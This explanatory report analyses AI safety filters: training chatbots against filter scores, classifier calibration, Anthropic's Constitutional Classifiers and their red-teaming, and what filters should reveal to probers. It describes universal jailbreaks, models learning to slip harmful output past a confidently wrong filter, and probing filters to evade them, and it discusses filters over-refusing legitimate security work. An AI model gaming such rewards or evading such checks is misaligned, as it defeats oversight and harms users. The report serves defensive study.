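Ball and Haupt compared the chatbots before and after training on 1,000 new prompts, always with the filter in place. GPT-4.1 scored what the user would see, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. The table shows average helpfulness, then average harmfulness, for the original chatbots and for those trained in each of three ways.

| Chatbot | Original | Boundary Guidance | Filter's score only | Helpfulness score only |
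|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness in all four chatbots. Helpfulness rose significantly in two of them, and the changes in the other two could be due to chance.

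These averages depend on the mix of prompts. The three larger chatbots became 0.18 to 0.33 points less helpful on harmful questions, but Ball and Haupt weighted the results to match the training data, in which only 11% of prompts were harmful questions. If the three types of prompt count equally, as they did in the test set, helpfulness falls slightly for all three larger chatbots. Some of that fall may be desirable, since a plain refusal gets the lowest mark even when refusing is the right response.

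### How much the boundary matters

The last column of the table weakens the case for Boundary Guidance. Training on helpfulness alone, with no information from the filter, worked about as well for the two larger Qwen chatbots and better for the smallest. Only Gemma clearly benefited from the filter's score, since training on helpfulness alone made it more harmful.

Training on the filter's score alone also worked for the three larger chatbots, but the smallest began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The same failure occurred in the Qwen3Guard experiment. Rewarding distance from the filter's decision boundary doesn't prevent it, because a refusal is about as far from the boundary as a response can get.

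Ball and Haupt criticise training a chatbot simply to pass the filter, but they did not train one that way. Their results therefore can't show whether rewarding distance from the boundary works better than rewarding low scores.

Another experiment rewarded chatbots for high filter scores when the prompt looked harmful, on the theory that the filter would catch openly harmful responses more easily. For the largest chatbot, the filter blocked 305 responses instead of 33, but average harmfulness still rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because the filter missed some harmful responses. Harmfulness also rose in two of the other three chatbots, and all four became less helpful.

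The choice of filter also mattered. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot on the score of a smaller filter, ShieldGemma 2B, its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. The choice of algorithm may also matter, since replacing GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, produced no significant change in either measure. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when a chatbot trained with one filter is deployed with a different one, as would happen whenever an operator updates the filter.

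### When the filter is confidently wrong

Boundary Guidance relies on the filter being right when its score is far from the threshold. If the filter confidently passes some kinds of harmful output, the chatbot can earn a high reward by producing more of them. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this danger and say they used strong models as graders partly to detect it.

GPT-4.1's grades are a useful check because GPT-4.1 supplied none of the training reward and graded only the responses that passed the filter. If the chatbots had learned to get harmful responses past the filter, average harmfulness should have risen, but it fell.

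A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed only the four chatbots trained solely on the filter's score. Its grades also showed all four becoming less harmful. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot and Gemma had gained slightly under GPT-4.1's grades but lost 0.24 and 0.20 points under Gemini's. Only the largest chatbot improved on both measures under Gemini's grades. Each result comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the figures would change if the training were repeated.

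There is independent evidence that the filter's confidence was often misplaced. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine filters, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy. They grouped each filter's decisions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. A filter that is 95% confident on average but right only 75% of the time has a gap of 20 points. Llama Guard 2 had an average gap of 23.2 points on four collections of chatbot responses. Filters in general tended to be overconfident, so a score far from the threshold is a weaker guarantee than Ball and Haupt's model assumes.

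Poor calibration before training doesn't prove that training will exploit it, though this may happen even if the filter's accuracy is good. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as a training signal.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested the danger directly by training two chatbots on scores from Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. The reward was 1 minus that probability, so it favoured passing the filter rather than distance from the boundary, but below the threshold both kinds of reward rise at the same rate as the probability falls. Two other models, which did not affect the reward, looked for harmful responses that Jev had passed with at least 93% confidence.

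According to the main one of these models, harmful responses that Jev missed became rarer in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven. In the main run with a Llama chatbot, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But they usually made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses, because training was faster at removing the ones Jev could detect.

The result was worse when Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's score to pass or fail. The rate of harmful responses that the filter confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A standard benchmark of harmful requests still showed the chatbot becoming safer, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem. Boundary Guidance uses a graded score, which is reassuring, but nobody has measured it in the same way.

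Lee and colleagues also showed the limits of using language models as graders. Two people labelled 200 responses from late in training, and the final labels identified ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. The graders also flagged harmless responses. When the main grader called a confidently passed response harmful, the final human label agreed only 13.3% of the time. The two people often disagreed, and they never both labelled a confidently passed response harmful. The kinds of harm that both GPT-4.1 and the filter miss could therefore have increased even if GPT-4.1 measured a fall in harmfulness.

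### Improving the filter's calibration instead

If the filter's confidence is unreliable, an operator could correct the confidence instead of training the chatbot. The usual method is temperature scaling, which converts the score to a logit, divides it by a constant T and converts it back. With T = 3, a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.73, and a score of 0.55 becomes about 0.52. A score of 0.5 stays the same, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before.

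*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested scaling on six general-purpose language models acting as filters. All six were overconfident, and scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change their decisions or the order of their confidence scores. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions. Scaling roughly halved the calibration error, but the detectors wrongly blocked just as many difficult harmless inputs as before.

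Temperature scaling wouldn't remove the danger in Boundary Guidance either. It doesn't change which responses are furthest from the boundary, so a harmful response that the filter confidently passes would still rank near the top. Scaling would only shrink the differences in reward, giving the filter less influence relative to the helpfulness score.

Accurate confidence is more useful for deciding which responses people should check, although this too depends mostly on the ranking. In Hu's tests, sending the least confident half of the decisions to human reviewers cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2. For OLMo 2, it was still about 25%, because many of the model's mistakes were confident ones. Lee and colleagues reduced such mistakes by raising the required confidence from 93% to 99%. The share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 11.2% to 1.9%,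 but 63% of all responses then needed a second opinion.

Correcting the ranking itself requires a better filter. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The assumption that works better determines the label. Because the filter has to account for the whole text, it should rely less on a few suspicious words. Its calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, and it made fewer overconfident mistakes.

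## Constitutional Classifiers, a filter built to withstand attack

Some people deliberately look for a safety filter's mistakes, so a filter can do well on ordinary requests and still fail in use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, built Constitutional Classifiers to withstand such attempts. The original filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mimicry and StylEx use generative models to explore an existing decision boundary, whereas Anthropic used language models to write training examples for both sides of the boundary, so that it would fall where Anthropic wanted.

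In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert can't check whether each answer is correct. Based on their most successful red-teamer's results, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for any one step. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the strategy that works for one step also works for the others.

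### Written rules and examples for both sides

The "constitution" is a written list of rules for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals, while the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

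A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removes any refusals, because a polite refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the filter to flag harmless text. Some of ToxiGen's labels were wrong for a similar reason.

Next, language models translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, while keeping the meaning the same. Each new version therefore keeps the original label, and the filter learns to respond to the content instead of the wording. Automated red-teaming adds more examples of attempted evasion, and contractors supply ordinary harmless requests.

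Sharma and colleagues found the rules about allowed content essential for limiting over-refusal, probably for the same reason that XSTest pairs safe requests with similar unsafe ones. A filter trained only on weapons questions and small talk could put the boundary almost anywhere between the two, and might block chemistry homework. Written rules also make the filter easier to update. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a category, generate new examples and retrain the filter.

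### Stopping a reply partway through

The 2025 system had two filters, one for the user's request and one for the chatbot's reply. Chatbots usually display a reply as they produce it, and an operator can't take back text that the user has already read, so the output filter scored the reply again after every token (a word or part of a word). If a score exceeded the threshold, the system stopped the reply.

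Training such a filter is awkward because each example has only one label, for the complete reply. Sharma and colleagues trained the filter to predict that label from every partial reply. The prediction after token t was

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t)

where s_t is the filter's score at that token and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. With ω = 0, each token's score counts separately, which keeps the early training stable. With ω = 1, only the highest score so far counts, which matches how the filter works in use. Suppose the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The reply stops at the second token, so the lower score at the third makes no difference.

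### Results of the 2025 version

Anthropic first tested a prototype that strongly favored security over convenience. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours in total. They tried to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if language models judged it to have at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained qualifying answers to all ten questions.

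One reported attack appeared to succeed only because a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues take this as a reason to test the whole deployed system as well as the classifier. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice.

A more practical version used a smaller model as the filter, with many more rules about harmless content and new thresholds. Automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

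Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration of its filters in February 2025, in which participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Two conditions made the demonstration easier to beat than a real deployment. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained them.

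### Judging the reply together with the request

The 2025 system evaluated each reply without the request, and some replies can't be understood on their own. "Forty minutes, then let it cool" could refer to a cake or a chemical reaction. Further testing by Anthropic showed that attackers could exploit this structural weakness.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then keeps scoring the reply in the context of the request as the chatbot writes. It needed no special training, because the existing input filter worked well when the researchers gave it the reply too.

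To compare the designs fairly, they set each threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then paid people to attack both systems and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier, less than half the rate.

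Such small counts are weak evidence of an improvement. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have exposed about four vulnerabilities, and would have exposed two or fewer roughly a fifth of the time by chance. The time needed to find an attack also suggests an improvement, but this too is based on few cases. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

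The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read every reply.

### Why two stages cost less

Nearly all conversations with a chatbot are plainly harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every one wastes most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the expensive one, which decides whether to block them. The average cost per exchange is

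C = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the screening classifier, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and f the share of traffic that the screening classifier escalates. In the first version of this design, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%. With c₂ set to 1, the cost is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, so screening saves more than half. About 77% of the remaining cost comes from the screening itself.

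The screening classifier saves compute because it escalates the traffic it flags instead of refusing it. Refusing 10% of traffic would make a chatbot unbearable to use, but a user whose harmless request is escalated and then cleared sees only a normal answer. The screening classifier can therefore have many false positives, which allows it to be small and use little compute.

The screening classifier must miss few harmful exchanges, however, because the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. If the screening classifier catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches only about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the screening threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections.

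This version used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Screening accounts for only part of that reduction, since a newer, more efficient version of the compute-heavy classifier cut computation threefold by itself. Screening still took most of the computation, so the next step was to make it use almost none.

### A linear classifier inside the chatbot

As a chatbot processes text, each layer of its network computes long lists of numbers called activations. The chatbot needs these anyway to choose its next word. A linear probe reuses them as the input to a linear classifier:

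p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the weights and constant as before, and σ converts the score into a probability. The decision boundary is therefore flat in the space of activations, but would be extremely complicated in the space of possible texts.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

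Training the probe raises the problem of partial replies again. Two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Their labels differ, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the harmless opening.

The researchers' solution gives each token a different weight in the training penalty:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

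In this formula, z_t is the probe's logit at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger a block. The sum runs over all the scored tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores. For example, if τ = 1 and a harmful reply has logits of −2, −1 and 3 at three points, the weights are about 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds almost no penalty, provided that the probe gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless reply, the formula puts nearly all the weight on any confident false alarm, which suits a filter that stops the whole reply at the first flag.

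On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the more compute-intensive classifier, but it had a higher rate of false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The comparison probably overstates how well the probe would do against live attackers, because recorded attacks can't adapt to a new filter.

The probe worked best in combination with the separate classifier, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers of different sizes. In the final system, the probe screens everything, and its logit still counts after an exchange is escalated:

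z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a chemistry question a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives it −3 (5%). The combined logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. At a threshold of 50%, the question would narrowly pass.

The formula for C accounts well for the saving in compute. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so C falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly an eightfold cut. The table shows the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared.

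| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

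The final design therefore costs about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the design adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### Reading the refusal rate

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The researchers ran the filter in the background and counted the exchanges it would have refused. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that earlier figure was based on about 19 refused conversations. Anthropic's later rebuild of the original design refused only 0.073%, and two of the designs in the table refused less than the final one.

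The published refusal rate is an average over all traffic, so it also does not show who gets refused. If one exchange in 200 concerned the relevant kinds of chemistry and biology, and all the refusals fell on those exchanges, the filter would be refusing 10% of them. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, and the published rate counts them together with the mistakes.

Anthropic suggests that future versions could train on targeted examples close to the line between allowed and disallowed content. RASS applied this approach to over-refusal, with small gains.

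### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming establish

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They could earn up to $35,000, and Anthropic gave them sample questions with the grading criteria. After 30 hours of work, one attack got through on more than five of the eight questions. No attack got answers to all eight with even half the detail an undefended model gives.

This shows that a universal jailbreak was hard for several motivated people to find with the time and rewards offered. It is weaker evidence that the final system is the most secure of the four. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would have exposed about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and protected chatbot.

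The result also does not establish that no universal jailbreak exists. Paid red-teamers failed to find one against the 2025 prototype, but a participant in the public demonstration later beat its successor. Similarly, nobody in the paid programme got all eight questions answered under the two-stage design without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

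The scoring also doesn't count attacks that get only a few questions answered. That is reasonable for weapons that take many steps to make, but a filter against some simpler harm could pass the same test and still let through everything an attacker needed.

In December 2025, uktech.news reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found improved safeguards, but that every system it tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass (*AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025). In February 2026, the institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

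Anthropic's fullest public statement since that report on how it deals with such attacks is its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, which does not mention the report. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps traffic records for 30 days to help it spot attacks spread over many requests. An outside programme had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

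### The filters on Claude Fable

By late 2026, Anthropic's most capable models came in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters, while Claude Mythos is the same model with some filters relaxed for approved organisations. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2025 documents, report that OpenAI also uses filters in two stages. OpenAI's first stage looks for sensitive topics, whereas the first stage in Cunningham and colleagues' system looks for attempted jailbreaks.

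When Fable's filters flag a request, an older and less capable Claude model usually answers it. This makes a false positive less harmful, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so the operator can set a more cautious threshold. Anthropic was very cautious at first and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, which probably explains why Fable 5 did so badly on standard medical questions when testers counted refusals.

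At launch, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges that Constitutional Classifiers refused. If a session had 20 exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 1% of sessions would be affected. The filters also block a much wider range of topics, which could easily account for the rest of the difference.

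A successful jailbreak of Fable 5 soon prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that the model had returned with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks others.

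Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a cybersecurity filter modelled on Constitutional Classifiers. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity. A separate classifier and the probe's score then together determine whether to block it. To build the training data, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, then added variations and automated attacks. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model does by itself, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

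Anthropic drew the boundary according to who it thinks benefits from each skill. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, because defenders usually have it. It won't look for them in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers more often work from those. Anthropic accepts that the filter will also block some people who have good reasons to examine compiled programs. It calls jailbreaking these safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, such as one that is easy to find, works on many tasks and takes little effort to turn into an attack.

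Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifier now separates harmful requests from harmless ones better, since raising the threshold alone would have let more of both through.

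### Legitimate security work that gets blocked

Security researchers objected to Fable's filters from the start. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported their complaints on 10 June. The complaints continued in November, when an engineer's blog post, *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), drew wide attention. The engineer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in one of his own projects. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work.

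The engineer could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several business days, showing an identity document and giving up special protections for his data, with no guarantee of approval. He also wanted to check whether published attacks would work against his own services, and said Claude had refused this kind of request before.

KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), a German article about the post, notes that this is one person's experience and that he didn't say which Claude model he used. It adds that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns. Under the policy, a blocked request is not in itself a violation, so the filter's boundary is stricter than the written rule.

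Better training might have prevented the block on a simple repair, but it can't fully solve the problem of testing published attacks. A website's owner and someone trying to break into it could send the same request, and a classifier that sees only the text must give both the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The operator needs information from outside the conversation, which is why the exemption process and restricted access to Mythos exist. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company had recently expanded its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

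The engineer's main objection was that criminals can use models without safeguards, so the filters mostly hinder defenders. He finished his analysis with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The objection is strong for work that such a model can do, because the filter delays the defender and hardly slows an attacker. It is weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, because the filter blocks help that an attacker can't easily get elsewhere.

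## What a filter should reveal, and to whom

A website's owner and an intruder can send a chatbot the same request. People who study a chatbot's safety filter are similarly hard to tell apart, because those who want to correct its mistakes and those who want to exploit them both send it inputs and note which ones it blocks. The operator has to decide how much the filter should reveal to them, often without knowing who they are.

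### The dual-use argument

Probing research is dual-use because an auditor and an evader both need the filter's answers to inputs they choose. With enough answers, either can find an error. The auditor reports it so that the operator can fix it, while the evader uses it to get harmful content through. Anything that makes errors easier to find, such as a detailed score or a published search method, therefore helps both.

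People who test a filter to improve it and people who test it to evade it both need its answers to inputs they choose, since probing works the same way whatever the tester intends. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters that must adapt to different rules, lists probing of moderation boundaries among the possible misuses of its own data. Its precautions include acceptable-use terms and short labels, which give only the decision and the category violated. The terms mostly restrain people who would have behaved well anyway, but the short labels limit what anyone can learn from the data.

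Research from 2024 found that image-safety classifiers can misjudge generated images, and researchers showed in 2026 that label-only access can be enough to probe ordinary image classifiers. Some errors also carry over from one classifier to another, as those found with NatADiff did, so hiding a filter completely would not hide all its mistakes. However, a deployed filter is harder to attack than a laboratory classifier because its operator can retrain it, combine it with other filters and suspend accounts.

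The claim that publication helps evaders has the least support. Publishing a method does harm only if evaders adopt it and it works better for them than what they already do. There is little direct evidence that either happens.

### How much publication adds

Evaders often don't need sophisticated methods. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports that it ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For two of the models the estimate was less than $300 each, and some of the techniques that worked on them were already public. Someone who can get past safeguards that cheaply gains little from a paper on decision boundaries.

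This counter-argument weakens as filters improve. The other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with its tools would cost more than $14,000. If a newly published method halved the cost of the search, an attacker would save at most $150 on either weak model but at least $7,000 on either strong one.

Safeguards have been getting stronger. According to the UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model generation and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Several hours is still not long, and FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

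An attacker can also switch to a weaker model. Details of how to get past a strong filter are therefore most dangerous when the model behind it can do something that weaker models can't, so the developers of the most capable models have the best reason to withhold those details. If public techniques already defeat a developer's filter, the developer gains little by keeping such details secret.

Publication helps defenders as well as evaders, and both effects matter in deciding what to publish. FAR.AI found that every weakness was to a known class of attack that other developers already had defences against in use. The developers of the two weak models could have learned from those defences.

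### Showing scores or only labels

An operator can see its filter's scores and has to decide who else should see them. A report for the British defence think tank RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), treats access to scores as a separate level. A tester with "black-box" access sees only final outputs and refusals, while one with "grey-box" access also sees logits (raw scores), which makes weaknesses easier to find and carries more risk. The report covers whole AI models, but the same distinction applies to filters.

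Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, a filter that judges a text by filling in hidden parts of it. They warn that more informative scores, and explanations that mark individual words, could help someone probe a moderation system or tailor text to get past it. When they revealed requests to several filters a little at a time, the other filters' scores often jumped from low to near certainty at a single suspicious phrase, while LLaDA-Guard's changed more gradually. This is part of LLaDA-Guard's advantage over its rivals, because an operator can learn more about a doubtful case from a gradual score. But an evader would also be better able to use it to check whether a change had helped.

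The same information helps honest users. In one example, a user asked a chatbot to describe the best ways to cause the end of the world. If that user complained about a refusal, LLaDA-Guard could mark the words responsible, so the operator could see whether the filter reacted to the request or just to an alarming phrase. LLaDA-Guard can also suggest a safer request. After it changed up to five words or word fragments, a second filter judged 60.7% of the rewritten prompts safe on average, with rates from 17% on one dataset to 99% on another. Some of those prompts may still have been harmful, because the second filter can also make mistakes, and these figures don't show how many.

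Hiding scores makes audits less sensitive. In the skin-cancer audit, a colour shift lowered one classifier's score by an average of 0.17. If the scores had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5, and each had fallen by exactly 0.17, only the images that started between 0.5 and 0.67 would have changed label, or about one in six. An auditor who saw the scores would see the effect in nearly every image, while one who saw only the labels would need several times as many images to measure it equally precisely.

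Also hiding the reasons for refusals makes the problem worse. Because those reasons were hidden, researchers couldn't find out why Claude Opus 5.5's refusals depended on the order of two options.

An operator can show different people different parts of a filter's output. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that returns a verdict, the most likely category of harm and a confidence score to the application that uses it. The application could show the user the verdict and the category, keep the confidence score in its records, and give approved auditors all three. A user who knows that a chemistry question triggered a weapons rule can rephrase it or appeal. The category also helps an evader, but much less than a score for every query would. Since repeated halving needs only labels, withholding scores can slow probing but can't be relied on to prevent it.

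### Limiting the number of queries

A cap on requests slows everyone down, but it tends to burden auditors more than evaders. An auditor usually wants to know how often errors occur and whom they affect, which takes far more requests than finding the one working error an evader may need.

If a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, an auditor would have to send 40,000 harmless requests to see about 20 mistakes. Under a cap of 1,000 requests a day, that would take 40 days, and an auditor comparing several groups of users would need 40 days for each group. The audit of five moderation services by Hartmann and colleagues used more than five million queries, or about a million per service. With the same daily cap on each service, it would have taken nearly three years, and the operators might have retrained their filters more than once in that time.

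A cap on each account also works best against people who stick to one account, and honest auditors are more likely than attackers to do that. It still makes careless mass probing harder and gives the operator time to notice a pattern. But a low cap for the public makes sense only if auditors can get a higher one.

Hurel and colleagues suggest ways to do this without giving evaluators unlimited access. The developer can restrict an evaluator to the functions needed for an agreed task, grant access for a fixed period, and set the login details to expire automatically. The evaluator then has to describe the work in advance, which suits planned measurements better than open-ended exploration. The skin-cancer audit was valuable partly because nobody knew beforehand which features it would find.

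### Watching patterns across requests

A long series of requests may show that an account is testing the filter systematically, even though each request alone reveals little about why someone sent it. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing query patterns, among other controls. But very few accounts belong to evaders, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag other people.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 belong to people probing the filter to evade it. A monitor that catches 95% of these probers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts would flag 95 probers and about 1,000 honest users. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to probers.

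The table shows how this changes with a better monitor, or with a second check that confirms 90% of the flagged probers and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged honest users.

| Monitor | Probers flagged | Honest users flagged | Probers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
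| As in the first row, plus a further check | 86 | 50 | 63% |

Catching every prober barely changes the share, because honest users still outnumber them ten to one. Reducing false alarms changes it much more, and so does checking again before acting. The second check misses nine more probers but spares about 950 honest people.

The example overstates the monitor's performance by assuming that its mistakes are random. The honest users whose behaviour most resembles probing are security researchers, content moderators and auditors. If 500 of the honest accounts belong to people testing the filter for good reasons, and the monitor flags 95% of them too, it flags another 475 accounts. The probers' share of flagged accounts falls to about 6%, and the people most likely to report a weakness are at high risk of losing access.

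So a flag is a reasonable ground for a closer look or a request for identification, but a poor one for suspending an account automatically. Registering auditors in advance would help, because the operator could exclude their accounts from the count. Monitoring also requires the operator to keep records of what people asked, which reduces every user's privacy.

### Combining filters

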